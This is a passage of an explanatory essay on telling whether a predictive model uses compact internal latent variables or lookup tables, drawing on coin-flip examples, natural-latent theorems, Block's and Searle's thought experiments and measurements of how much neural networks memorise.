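# Internal latent variables or lookup tables: how to tell which a predictive model uses, and which one learning favours

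## Latent variables, mediation and lookup tables

Some predictive models condense their input into a small internal quantity and compute every forecast from it. Others store a forecast for each possible input and look it up when needed. Both kinds can make exactly the same predictions, so we can't tell them apart from their predictions alone. The problem is older than modern AI. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) recounts how the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block devised thought experiments around 1980 about systems that converse by looking up their replies. Researchers can now study the problem experimentally in artificial neural networks, because they can read and change any number inside a network.

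### One coin and two predictors

Suppose a mint makes two kinds of coin in equal numbers. One kind lands heads 90% of the time, the other 10%. Someone picks a coin at random, flips it twenty times, and asks a predictor for the probability that the next flip lands heads.

A counting predictor keeps only the number of heads, $k$, which can take 21 values. A head is nine times as likely from the heads-heavy coin as from the other, and a tail is one-ninth as likely. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, therefore gives odds of $9^{2k-20}$ to 1 that the coin is heads-heavy. If $p$ is the probability that the coin is heads-heavy, the forecast is $0.9p + 0.1(1-p)$. Ten heads give even odds and a forecast of 0.5. Eleven give odds of 81 to 1 and a forecast of 0.890, and nine give odds of 1 to 81 and a forecast of 0.110.

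A table predictor stores a forecast, worked out in advance, for each of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of twenty flips. When a sequence arrives, the predictor finds its row and reads off the number, without doing any arithmetic. Exactly ten heads occur in 184,756 of the sequences, so 0.5 appears in that many rows, but nothing in the table marks those rows as belonging together.

The list is a lookup table, a store that holds a precomputed answer for each possible input, or for each input of some kind. According to Yetman, such a table is distinctive because it retrieves its output rather than generating it. A printed multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, but any function with finitely many inputs can in principle be stored as a complete table. The coin forecast is such a function, and the two predictors agree on every input.

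### Mediation in the world

The coin flips are observables, quantities that a model predicts or receives as input. The coin's bias is a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that helps explain or predict the observables.

Any two flips of the same coin agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), so one flip is evidence about another. Before any flips, heads and tails are equally likely, so the next flip carries one bit of uncertainty. After one flip, the uncertainty about another falls to about 0.68 bits. The difference, 0.32 bits, is the mutual information between the two flips. If the forecaster knows the bias, the mutual information drops to zero, because the flips are related only through the bias. For example, if the bias is 0.9, the next flip lands heads with probability 0.9 whatever the earlier result.

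This is mediation in the statistical sense, meaning that two sets of observables are independent once the latent variable is known. Psychologists used a version of this set-up in the bookbag-and-poker-chip task of the 1960s, in which people watched chips being drawn from one of two bags with different colour mixtures and estimated after each draw which bag it was. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) adapted the task to language models and wrote out the general form, in which a hidden quantity generates both the evidence and the thing to forecast, and the two are independent given that quantity. Some latent variables can also be estimated well from any one of the parts they connect. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study this class in *Natural Latents*. The bias of a coin comes close to belonging to it when each part contains many flips.

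The head count also mediates, but only between the first twenty flips and later ones. Once a forecaster knows the count, the order of the first twenty flips doesn't improve a forecast of later flips, so the count is what statisticians call a sufficient statistic. It doesn't make the first twenty flips independent of one another. If ten of them were heads, including the first, the chance that the second was also a head is 9 in 19, slightly less than half. All the flips are independent only given the bias, which is a property of the coin, whereas the count is something a predictor can store.

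### Mediation inside a mechanism

Mediation also has a causal sense. An internal variable causally mediates between an input and an output when the input affects the output by changing that variable. Testing for this requires intervening on the variable. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual measure, the indirect effect, which is the difference in output between a normal run and a run on the same input with the variable forced to another value. For example, if the counting predictor is given a sequence with eleven heads and its stored 11 is overwritten with a 9, its forecast falls from 0.890 to 0.110, although the flips have not changed.

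The table predictor has no internal variable for the bias that an experimenter could overwrite. Altering one row changes the forecast for one sequence and leaves the other 1,048,575 unchanged. Yet in the coin itself, the bias still mediates between early and late flips, and the table's forecasts respect this perfectly. A variable can therefore mediate in the world without being part of the predictor. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) makes the same distinction between "behind-data" causality, in the process that produced the data, and "within-model" causality, in the computation.

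A model that uses a latent variable is easy to confuse with one that uses a lookup table, because a latent variable can often be derived from a model's predictions even if the model does not use one. Bruno de Finetti's theorem covers sequences that can continue indefinitely and whose probability does not depend on their order. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) explains that the probabilities for each next observation in such a sequence are enough to define a full Bayesian model, including its hidden parameter. If the observations are coin flips, such forecasts can always be described as those of someone with beliefs about the coin's bias, whether or not the model that produced them represents that bias internally. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) ask whether the predictions of large language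 models (LLMs) behave in a Bayesian way, and state that they are not claiming the models are explicitly Bayesian.

The output can also mislead. Each of the 21 head counts gives a different forecast, so the count can be recovered from the table's answer, given enough decimal places, but it would be odd to conclude that the table counts heads. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, exclude such cases by definition. They define a world model as an internal representation of the state of the world, which need not predict the effects of actions. A simple function must be able to read the state from the middle of the network, and no comparably simple function may be able to read it from the raw input or the output, because then finding it in the middle would be no surprise. They would say that a program that perfectly predicts every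 tic-tac-toe position from a table of move sequences has no model of the game.

### What a neural network is and what training does

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The results, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. Researchers often call a single activation a neuron. The network computes new activations for each input, using the same weights.

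Training sets the weights, which usually start at random values. The network makes a prediction on an example, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong the prediction is. The training program works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process on more examples, often millions of times. In ordinary prediction training the loss depends only on the predictions, so a network that counted heads would get the same loss as one that had memorised all the sequences.

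Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained small transformers on almost exactly the coin described above. Transformers are the design behind today's language models, and they use a mechanism called attention, which lets the calculation at each position draw on earlier positions. Feder and Urbanke trained one two-layer network on coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8, in equal proportion, and another on coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. When both were tested on coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8, the first network's loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. Exact Bayesian calculation gives a difference of 2.290 bits.

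Every training sequence in the experiment comes from a new coin, so the weights can learn only what all the coins share, which is that the bias is 0.2 or 0.8. The activations have to carry any evidence about the current coin. Feder and Urbanke explain the match by proposing that attention accumulates counts and later steps turn them into a forecast. A transformer could plausibly work this way, but the agreement in bits would look the same if the network did something else.

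In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) prove that if a perfect predictor of coin-like data splits into an early stage and a late stage, whatever passes between the stages must be a sufficient statistic. The theorem does not require compression, because the complete sequence is also a sufficient statistic. A table predictor that passes all twenty flips to its list therefore satisfies it. To look for compression, Zhang and colleagues examined trained transformers using a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. From the activations at the tenth item in a sequence, a probe could recover the summary statistics of the first ten items and the tenth item itself, but the other nine only noisily.

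A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. To test for use, Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 tiny transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, and then altered their activations. The training data were groups of three symbols in which the value of one symbol influenced the other two. When the networks had seen only one of the influenced symbols, their activations shifted along a direction that tracked the likely value of the common cause. Pushing the activations further along this direction changed the predictions for the cause and the remaining symbol together, roughly as Bayes's rule requires. The direction therefore played a mediating role in the model, as the common cause did in the data. It encoded only which way the evidence pointed, and a later rescaling step set the strength of the evidence according to how many symbols had appeared.

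### Between the extremes

Real systems can mix lookup tables with internal variables, and the coin example allows several such mixtures. In one, two tables of 1,024 rows each turn the first ten and the last ten flips into head counts, and a third table of 121 rows turns each pair of counts into a forecast. Together, these 2,169 rows give the same forecasts as the million-row list. No part of the device holds the total number of heads, but each half-count causally mediates the effect of its own ten flips on the forecast. Yetman considers a related proposal about language models, the fuzzy hash table, which groups similar inputs into buckets and returns one answer per bucket. He argues that the buckets are plausibly learned representations of the input, so the proposal is not a real alternative to internal variables.

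A patchwork of heuristics is a looser arrangement in which many narrow rules or small tables together produce the behaviour, with no single shared variable. One rule might forecast 0.9 when the last three flips contain at least two heads and 0.1 otherwise, which alone identifies the right kind of coin 97.2% of the time. A few dozen such rules, applied to different stretches of the sequence, could forecast very well even if nothing in the system represented the bias or the count.

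An input can also affect an output through a bypass, a route that does not pass through the proposed mediator. Suppose the counting predictor also stores answers for the 42 sequences in which at most one flip differs from the rest, and these make up 39% of the sequences it will receive. Overwriting the count has no effect on them, because the answer comes straight from the stored table. On the other 61%, the count determines the prediction. Without overwriting, the predictions are perfect on all sequences. In the terms of causal mediation analysis, whose foundations Pearl reviews in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, the input has a direct effect through the table and an indirect effect through the count.

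Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model causally complete if it determines the whole output, and partial if it determines only some aspect of it. Their example of a partial model is a neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to continue Amazon reviews. Forcing the neuron's value made the continuations positive or negative but did not determine the next character. They call a model local if it works only for some inputs. They add that a network could hold a good world model in one part of its activations while the later layers read from another part, and they think many networks may combine a world model with miscellaneous heuristics.

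Large language models given coin flips show something close to a bypass. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models either a written-out record of flips or a statement of the head and tail counts, then added new flips to measure how many observations the earlier evidence was worth. For an ideal reasoner, 64 flips are worth 64 observations in either form. For the models, they were worth 20 to 53 as a record and 9 to 151 as a summary, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. They conclude that the models carry forward an answer without the evidence behind it, and return to the text whenever they need the evidence. When they edited activations to install the answer that a record would have produced, sixteen new flips erased it in the two models with 8 billion parameters. But when a model first reasoned in writing and wrote down the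 counts, 64 flips were worth 58 to 67 in both forms. The answer followed the written count even when that count was wrong, which shows that the written count was acting as the mediator.

### Why compact variables might be common, and why it matters

Lookup tables entered the discussion of AI alignment as an objection. In the dialogue *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, a grant evaluator asks Wentworth about results that relate the latent variables of one model to those of another, and remarks that a system might have no such variables and "could just be a big pre-computed lookup table." The reply is that this is possible, but that there are reasons to expect models rich in mediation to be instrumentally convergent. Something is instrumentally convergent if it is useful for most goals, as money is for people, and can therefore be expected in many systems with different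 aims.

The coin suggests why a latent variable might qualify. The probability that the coin is heads-heavy is useful for forecasting the next flip, betting on the number of heads in the next hundred, and deciding what the coin is worth to a gambler, whereas a table of next-flip forecasts is useful only for the first. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an introduction to Wentworth and Lorell's work, argues more broadly that agents which predict and steer well will need compact causal models of the world, with heuristics and approximations layered on top. These are reasons to think latent variables are useful, but they don't establish whether training finds them.

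Much of the interest comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* attributes most of the field's value to matching structures inside a network to things in the world that people also have concepts for. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a language model that refuses a request. The refusal may have depended on an internal variable for toxicity or merely on the mention of a particular demographic group. A refusal based on the toxicity variable is much more likely to carry over safely to new requests, and an engineer who found that variable could monitor or adjust it. If the network instead refused by consulting thousands of unrelated stored cases, there would be no such variable to find, however well its refusals matched human judgements of toxicity.

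## Why good predictions do not show that a latent variable exists

In *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, the remark about a lookup table was an objection to a mathematical claim. Suppose two models make the same predictions about a gas. One represents temperature, and the other contains an unfamiliar variable that mediates between distant chunks of the gas. Wentworth claims that temperature must then be a function of the unfamiliar variable, so anyone who knew that variable could work out the temperature, whatever else the variable contained. The objection was that the second model might have no such variable. Wentworth agreed, and called instrumental convergence "a separate story".

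Given the objection, the claim applies only to systems that have a mediator. Predicting well therefore does not guarantee that an AI system contains concepts such as temperature.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Wentworth and Lorell prove the claim for two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to some observables but may explain them with different latent variables. The observables come in two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Write $H(A \mid B)$ for the uncertainty about $A$, in bits, that remains for someone who knows $B$. Write $I(A;B \mid C)$ for the mutual information between $A$ and $B$ that remains for someone who knows $C$. The theorem has two conditions:

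- Mediation: the two parts are independent given a variable $M$, so $I(X_1;X_2 \mid M) = 0$.
- Redundancy: either part alone determines a variable $R$, so $H(R \mid X_1) = H(R \mid X_2) = 0$.

It follows that $H(R \mid M) = 0$, so $M$ determines $R$. A natural latent meets both conditions, so if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any mediator Bob might use.

Adding two numbers picked at random from 0 to 99 gives an exact example. Let $X_1$ be the units digits of the two numbers and of their sum, and let $X_2$ be all the digits further left. For 27 + 35 = 62, the units digits are 7, 5 and 2, which imply a carry of 1. The other digits are 2, 3 and 6, which imply the same carry, because 2 + 3 is one less than 6. Someone who knows the carry learns nothing more about either part from the other, so the carry is a natural latent. Wentworth used the carry in the dialogue to explain mediation,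 although he thought adding machines were of little interest because numbers are already compressed. By the theorem, any variable in another adding machine that mediates between the same two parts must determine the carry, even if that machine stores numbers in a different format.

The proof is short. Compute one copy of $R$ from $X_1$ and another from $X_2$. The copies are identical, so for someone who knows $M$, the uncertainty about $R$ equals the information that the copies share. Processing data cannot create shared information, so the copies share no more than $X_1$ and $X_2$ do:

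$$H(R \mid M) = I(R;R \mid M) \le I(X_1;X_2 \mid M) = 0.$$

In practice the conditions usually hold only approximately. Suppose that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share up to $\epsilon_{med}$ bits given $M$, and that each part leaves up to $\epsilon_{red}$ bits of uncertainty about $R$. Each of the two estimates of $R$ then adds its own error:

$$H(R \mid M) \le I(R;X_1 \mid M) + \epsilon_{red} \le I(X_1;X_2 \mid M) + 2\epsilon_{red} \le \epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}.$$

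If we divide twenty flips of one of the mint's coins into two batches of ten, either batch reduces the uncertainty about which kind of coin it is from 1 bit to about 0.0027 bits. Any exact mediator between the batches therefore leaves at most 0.0054 bits. Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case, in which the bias could be anything from 0 to 1 and each batch has 1,000 flips. They take $R$ to be the majority result of the first batch. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about $R$, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair, so the coin's bias determines $R$ to within about 0.12 bits. These bounds still assume that Alice's and Bob's predictions match exactly, which is rarely true of two real models.

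The guarantee thus assumes that the predictions match, that Alice's latent is natural, and that Bob's latent mediates. The lookup-table objection applies only to the assumption about Bob. Suppose he adds numbers by consulting a list of 10,000 sums. His answers match Alice's on every pair, and the carry is still a natural latent of the digits, but he may have no latent variable to which the theorem could apply. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their result covers only agents whose latents fully explain the interactions between the observables.

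### Block's conversation table

The objection is much older than the theorem. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, traces it to 1956, when Claude Shannon and John McCarthy argued that a definition of thinking must take into account how a machine arrives at its responses. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), developed the idea in full against the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He first improved the definition of intelligence behind the test, so that a system counts as intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those nobody actually makes.

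Block then described a machine that meets the definition. Programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. A smaller version uses a branching tree that stores one reply to each possible remark at each point. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and therefore that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

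He still allowed that intelligent systems could work in different ways. If Martians behaved like people but had quite different psychological mechanisms, he thought it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. Similarly, two predictors might both use latent variables, but different ones.

The obvious objection is that no such table could exist, because there are too many possible conversations. Block answered that his opponents were analysing a concept, and a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute that analysis. McDermott reports that Copeland and Proudfoot argue in response that Turing never meant to define thinking and only needed his test to work in the actual world. An engineer examining a real network also only needs a test that works in the actual world, so the engineer can treat physical limits on storage as evidence against a lookup table, even though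 they didn't matter to Block's argument.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that the definition could also require a system to avoid exponentially growing search. Block replied that adding this requirement would concede his point, since it concerns how the system works internally. Dowe and Hájek, whose proposal McDermott also describes, would require a program that passes the test to be of reasonable size, so that it must compress its information about the world.

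### Where the table came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply, in *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), is about consciousness rather than intelligence. Yudkowsky imagines a giant lookup table that controls a human body and writes philosophy papers about its inner life, and he asks how such an improbable object came to exist. If someone computed the entries from a specification of a human brain, then the papers come from that computation, and the table transmits them as a mobile phone transmits speech. If someone generated tables at random and selected one that behaved like a human, then the papers come from whatever did the selecting. He concedes that a table drawn by pure chance would not be conscious.

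Block compared his machine to a two-way radio, and to a chess player who plays two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. But he added in a footnote that a table produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would still be elementary.

Applied to latent variables, Yudkowsky's reply places the structure in the process that produced the table, not in the table itself. Whoever filled in the million-row coin table probably counted heads, but the finished table holds no count. The process that produced the table need not have used a latent variable either. A clerk with enough coins could fill in each row by recording how often heads followed that sequence, without thinking about bias. The latent variable would then be the coins' bias, which neither the clerk nor the table needed to represent. A table's origin can explain why it predicts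 well, but it doesn't give an engineer anything inside the table to monitor or adjust.

McDermott questions whether the table differs sharply from an ordinary program. He imagines a program that simulates a person well enough to converse for an hour. It runs in a loop, reading each remark, updating its store of beliefs and replying. Compilers, the software that prepares programs to run, often speed up a loop by "unrolling" it, which means writing out repeated steps as separate instructions. Since the hour and the number of possible remarks are both finite, a long series of such changes can turn the program into an enormous set of if-then rules equivalent to Block's table. No step changes what the program does, and McDermott finds no plausible point at which its intelligence would disappear.

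The counting predictor can be unrolled in the same way. The original program adds 1 to a stored number whenever a head appears. Unrolled completely, it becomes a tree with 1,048,576 endpoints, and the programmer can work out the forecast at each endpoint in advance and delete the count. The forecasts are the same, but interventions have different effects. In the original, one instruction that replaces a count of 11 with 9 changes the forecast for every sequence with eleven heads. In the unrolled version, an experimenter would have to edit 167,960 endpoints to do the same. McDermott may be right that complete unrolling preserves intelligence, but it removes the shared variable. The change can also be gradual. A program unrolled for only the first ten flips has 1,024 branches, each of which sets a count that the program then updates as usual.

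### Mediators that every predictor has

Some mediators are unavoidable, so the objection that a table might have no mediator is wrong if taken literally. Wentworth and Lorell point out that $X_1$ itself mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, because someone who already knows the first part learns nothing more about the second by being told the first again. They use this fact to prove a converse of their result. Bob might use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, so Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of his only if each part alone determines hers, which is the redundancy condition. Among latents that mediate, therefore, only natural latents have this guarantee. But if Bob's latent is a copy of the units digits, the guarantee means only that he could work out the carry from those digits, not that he does.

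Causal mediators can be just as trivial. Each pair of numbers in Bob's list of sums has a row address, such as 2735 for 27 + 35. The inputs affect the answer only through this address, and changing it to 2835 changes the answer from 62 to 63. The address therefore passes a causal test, although it is only the two inputs written side by side.

A whole layer of a neural network mediates between input and output for the same reason, if no connection skips it. Replacing all its activations with those from another input gives the output for that other input, whatever the layer contains. Block's machine also has a mediator, which is its current position in the conversation tree. McDermott treats this position as the machine's internal state and estimates that about 6 kilobytes could record it, even though the tree itself is enormous. But the position identifies every remark the judge has made,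 so it doesn't summarise the conversation.

### Latent variables that only the observer uses

An analyst can also find a compact mediator in a table's answers when the table has no such variable. Computational mechanics, an approach to complex systems associated with the physicist James Crutchfield, does this by grouping histories that give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next. These groups are called causal states. Despite the name, they are defined only by probabilities and can be found without changing anything inside a system.

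An observer can apply the recipe to the coin table by grouping rows that give the same forecast for the next flip. For this coin, those rows also give the same forecasts for all later flips. This produces 21 groups, one for each head count, and no coarser grouping of the histories would predict as well. The group label could serve as a latent variable, but the table never computes it. The observer created the groups by comparing forecasts, and would get the same groups from the counting predictor because its forecasts are identical.

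A researcher can record a network's outputs, group inputs that lead to similar predictions, and find a neat set of states. This shows how the predictions are structured. To show that the network itself has these states, the researcher must also find something inside it that represents them and affects what it does next.

### How small a mediator can be

Size separates the coin's bias from a copy of the data, and information theory offers a way to measure it. In 1975 Aaron Wyner defined the common information of two observables as the smallest amount of information about them that any mediator can carry:

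$$C(X_1;X_2) = \min_{M:\, I(X_1;X_2 \mid M)=0} I(X_1,X_2;M).$$

The least information a mediator can carry about $X_1$ and $X_2$ is never smaller than their mutual information, because a mediator has to account for everything they share, but it can be larger. Two flips of one of the mint's coins have 0.32 bits of mutual information. A copy of the first flip mediates between them and carries 1 bit about the pair. The coin's bias is also a mediator, and it carries 0.742 bits. Wyner derived a formula for the minimum for pairs of this kind, and it gives the same 0.742 bits, so no mediator between two flips carries less information about them than the bias does.

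With longer sequences the differences are greater:

| Mediator between two batches of ten flips | Information about the flips, in bits |
|---|---|
| Copy of the first batch, or its row address | 5.69 |
| Number of heads in the first batch | 2.84 |
| Bias of the coin | 1.00 |
| Lower limit (mutual information between the batches) | 0.995 |

The bias is almost at the lower limit because it is almost a natural latent. An exact natural latent, such as the carry in addition, reaches the limit. The carry is 1 for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, so it holds 0.993 bits, which is all the information that the two parts share. A copy of the units digits holds 6.64 bits.

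A related measure, common entropy, counts all the information in the mediator, including any unrelated to the observables. *Applications of Common Entropy for Causal Inference* (2018) uses it as a lower bound when inferring causes from data. Any set of variables that makes two observables independent must have at least that much entropy, so a researcher can reject sets with less. The same reasoning could show that a proposed variable inside a network is not the complete mediator. If its entropy is below the bound, some information must bypass it.

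*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* considers mediators with a fixed limit on their entropy. Within that limit, the best approximate mediator is the one with the largest sum of mutual information with each observable. Information about the coin's bias counts twice in this sum because it bears on both batches, whereas information about the order of flips within one batch counts only once. A system with little storage therefore mediates best by storing the bias. This result depends on the limit, and a system with plenty of storage does not have to prioritise the bias in this way.

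### Criteria for a mediator worth finding

A useful test should accept the carry in an adding machine and reject row addresses, whole layers and groupings that exist only in an observer's notes. First, the mediator should hold much less information than the inputs it summarises, which excludes copies, addresses and most whole layers. Wyner's common information is the least information the mediator can hold, but it is hard to calculate for data as complicated as images or text.

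It is not enough for a mediator to have few possible values, because a system's final answer can also have few. The coin table's forecast takes only 21 values, and the input affects the output through it. Several outputs should therefore depend on the mediator. A predictor that answers several kinds of question about a coin should use the same internal variable for all of them, since separate tables could give the same answers without sharing a variable. In the sum 67 + 35 = 102, the carry affects both the tens digit and the hundreds digit, and without it the machine would answer 92.

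Finally, an experimenter should be able to predict how changing the mediator will affect inputs that were not used to find it. If a machine uses a carry, forcing it from 1 to 0 should lower the sum by ten. An experimenter who located the carry using a few dozen sums could then predict the result for thousands of others. Bob's table fails this test because changing the stored answer for 27 + 35 does not affect 28 + 35, and changing any single entry would not lower both. The observer's grouping of table rows also fails, because there is nowhere in the table to make the change.

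A system can meet these criteria to different degrees. Researchers can measure how many bits a variable holds, how many outputs depend on it, and the share of new inputs for which intervening on it has the predicted effect. The counting predictor with a bypass, for instance, would pass the intervention test on only 61% of its inputs.

The criteria also do not require a system to calculate anything. An adding machine could look up the two units digits in a 100-row table, which gives the last digit of the sum and a carry, and then look up the carry and the two tens digits in a second, 200-row table. It would work entirely by lookup, yet its carry would be small, would affect several digits of the answer and would have predictable effects when changed.

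## How large a lookup table must be, and what real ones achieve

The adding machine with a carry has 300 rows in its two tables, while Bob's complete list of sums has 10,000. For ten-digit numbers, the complete list needs $10^{20}$ rows, one for each pair of numbers. The machine with a carry still needs only 300, because it reuses its second table for every further digit. This comparison supports a general argument that real systems can't be complete lookup tables, because a table covering long and varied inputs would be too large to store or to learn. The argument is sound, but it rules out less than it might seem to.

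### Counting the rows

The number of rows in the coin table grows exponentially, doubling with each extra flip. A table for text grows faster, because each extra word can be any of thousands. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{20}$ possible sequences of five words.

Most of those sequences are gibberish, so a table could leave them out. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, assumes that English carries about 5 bits of information per word, as if each word came from 32 equally likely options. Counting only typical English makes the table far smaller, but it still grows exponentially:

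| Length of text | All sequences | Typical English sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 5 words | $10^{20}$ | $3 \times 10^{7}$ |
| 10 words | $10^{40}$ | $10^{15}$ |
| 20 words | $10^{80}$ | $10^{30}$ |
| 50 words | $10^{200}$ | $2 \times 10^{75}$ |

Shieber used the 5-bit figure to calculate how long a table could keep up a conversation. A table that filled the observable universe, with one bit in every cube of space about $10^{-35}$ metres wide, would run out of room after 37 seconds at 200 words a minute. Signals could not cross such a table in time to fetch a reply, and allowing for this lowers the limit to 27 seconds. A universe ten times as old would add less than a second to the 37-second limit. A ball of memory one mile in radius, with a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, would last 5.6 seconds, or about 19 words. Block's table has to cover an hour of conversation, and McDermott estimates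 that it would have about $10^{17,500}$ nodes, even with limits on what the judge may type.

A table's entries also have to come from data. Suppose the clerk fills in the coin table by watching real coins, and records as many sequences as the table has rows. Only about 44,000 rows, or 4%, would then have an entry, because the same common sequences keep coming up. Those rows would cover 98% of future sequences, leaving the other 2% without a forecast. If the clerk grouped the same records by head count instead, all 21 counts would almost certainly have entries, and even the rarest, ten heads, would have about seven records. Grouping by head count lets the clerk use records of one sequence to make the forecast for another with the same count, which isn't possible with a separate row for each sequence.

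### Whether size marks understanding

Computer scientists contrast exponential growth with polynomial growth, in which the resources needed rise as a fixed power of the input length, such as its square. The counting predictor's memory stays well within polynomial growth. For 1,000 flips, it needs 10 bits to store the count, whereas the table needs about $10^{301}$ rows.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson discusses whether this gap could distinguish tables from minds. Searle had argued that a program could hold a conversation without understanding anything. Many critics replied that his argument relies on readers imagining something as simple as a giant lookup table, which could not fit in the universe. To explain how a compact, efficient program could converse, they said, we would have to suppose that it represents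 abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson points out that this implies two programs could behave identically, yet one would understand and the other would not, because of their sizes. He calls the reply "extremely interesting" but is reluctant to take a position on it.

Aaronson himself concludes only that anyone who claims no computer could pass the Turing test must argue about the time or memory a computer would need. Any conversation people could have is finite (he allows a generous $10^{20}$ bits), so a finite table could in principle give all the right replies.

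Compactness can be treated as evidence of internal variables, but there are several reasons not to equate it with understanding. A lookup table's exponential growth describes what happens as inputs get ever longer, whereas an actual network has a fixed size and a maximum input length. Aaronson acknowledges that it is unclear whether the Turing test makes sense for conversations of arbitrary length. Unrolling a program, as in McDermott's example, also makes it exponentially larger without changing what it does. Finally, the mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson that an efficient program for passing the test might exist but take exponential resources to find. Training a network is a search of this kind, so it may not find a compact solution even if one exists.

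### When a latent variable pays for itself

A more exact way to compare a table with a latent variable is by description length, which is the number of bits needed to write down a model plus the number needed to write down the data using that model. A latent variable is worth including if it saves more bits than it takes to specify.

Suppose someone wants to transmit twenty flips of one of the mint's coins. Sent as they are, the flips take 20 bits. Alternatively, the sender can spend one bit on saying which kind of coin it is and then use a code that is shorter for the likely side. Each flip now costs 0.469 bits on average, a saving of 0.531. One flip does not repay the bit spent on the bias, but two flips do, and twenty save 9.6 bits overall. The receiver also needs instructions for decoding. If these take 1,000 bits, they pay for themselves after 104 coins. In general, suppose the variable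 costs $b$ bits per coin and saves $s$ bits on each of $n$ flips, and the instructions take $L$ bits. Over $m$ coins, the variable pays if

$$m\,(ns - b) > L.$$

McDermott describes a similar saving for a machine that holds a conversation. Block's machine needs a separate branch of its tree for each name the judge might give early on, such as Pradeep, Fred or Michio, and these branches are identical except for the name. A program that stores the name in a variable needs only one such branch, so with 10,000 possible names, a 14-bit variable replaces 9,999 copies.

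Some data cannot be compressed this way. The phone numbers of a thousand strangers cannot be derived from any smaller variable, so a system that gives them correctly has to store them. The size of a table also depends on how it is represented. A very short counting program can generate the complete coin table. The table needs a lot of storage only in a system that has to hold every row, as a network that answered by lookup would have to do in its weights.

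### How much a network can store

A network's parameters are its weights and any other numbers learned in training. The number of bits each parameter can hold limits the size of any lookup table inside the network, and researchers have measured it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Each token came from 2,048 equally likely options, so each sequence contained exactly 704 bits and no general rule could shorten it. They counted any bits that a trained model saved when encoding a sequence as memorised.

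In models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, the total amount memorised rose as the datasets grew, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits of precision for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for memorisation.

Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a figure of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits in transformers trained on random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured small add-on modules for existing language models and found at least 2 bits in one of them. The results depend on what the model has to store and how long it trains, but they all fall between about 0.8 and 4 bits per parameter.

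At 3.6 bits per parameter, the complete coin table would fit in a network of about 1.3 million parameters, so its size alone does not rule out memorisation. Size does rule out memorisation for the transformers that Feder and Urbanke trained, which made forecasts on sequences of 256 flips, because a table for the last forecast would have more than $10^{76}$ rows. For text, a network with a trillion parameters could store 3.6 trillion bits if the same rate held at that size. At one bit per typical English sequence, that is enough to cover all typical sequences of eight words, but not of nine.

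Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text, where general patterns can help. The models memorised small datasets almost completely. Their predictions on new text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity, and improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. Morris and colleagues mention a theory that a model without room to store examples separately has to share information between them. This agrees with the description-length argument, although the shared information could as easily be many narrow rules as a few latent variables. The training sets of large language models far exceed the models' capacity. Morris and colleagues mention one model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of that.

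### Predicting text by looking it up

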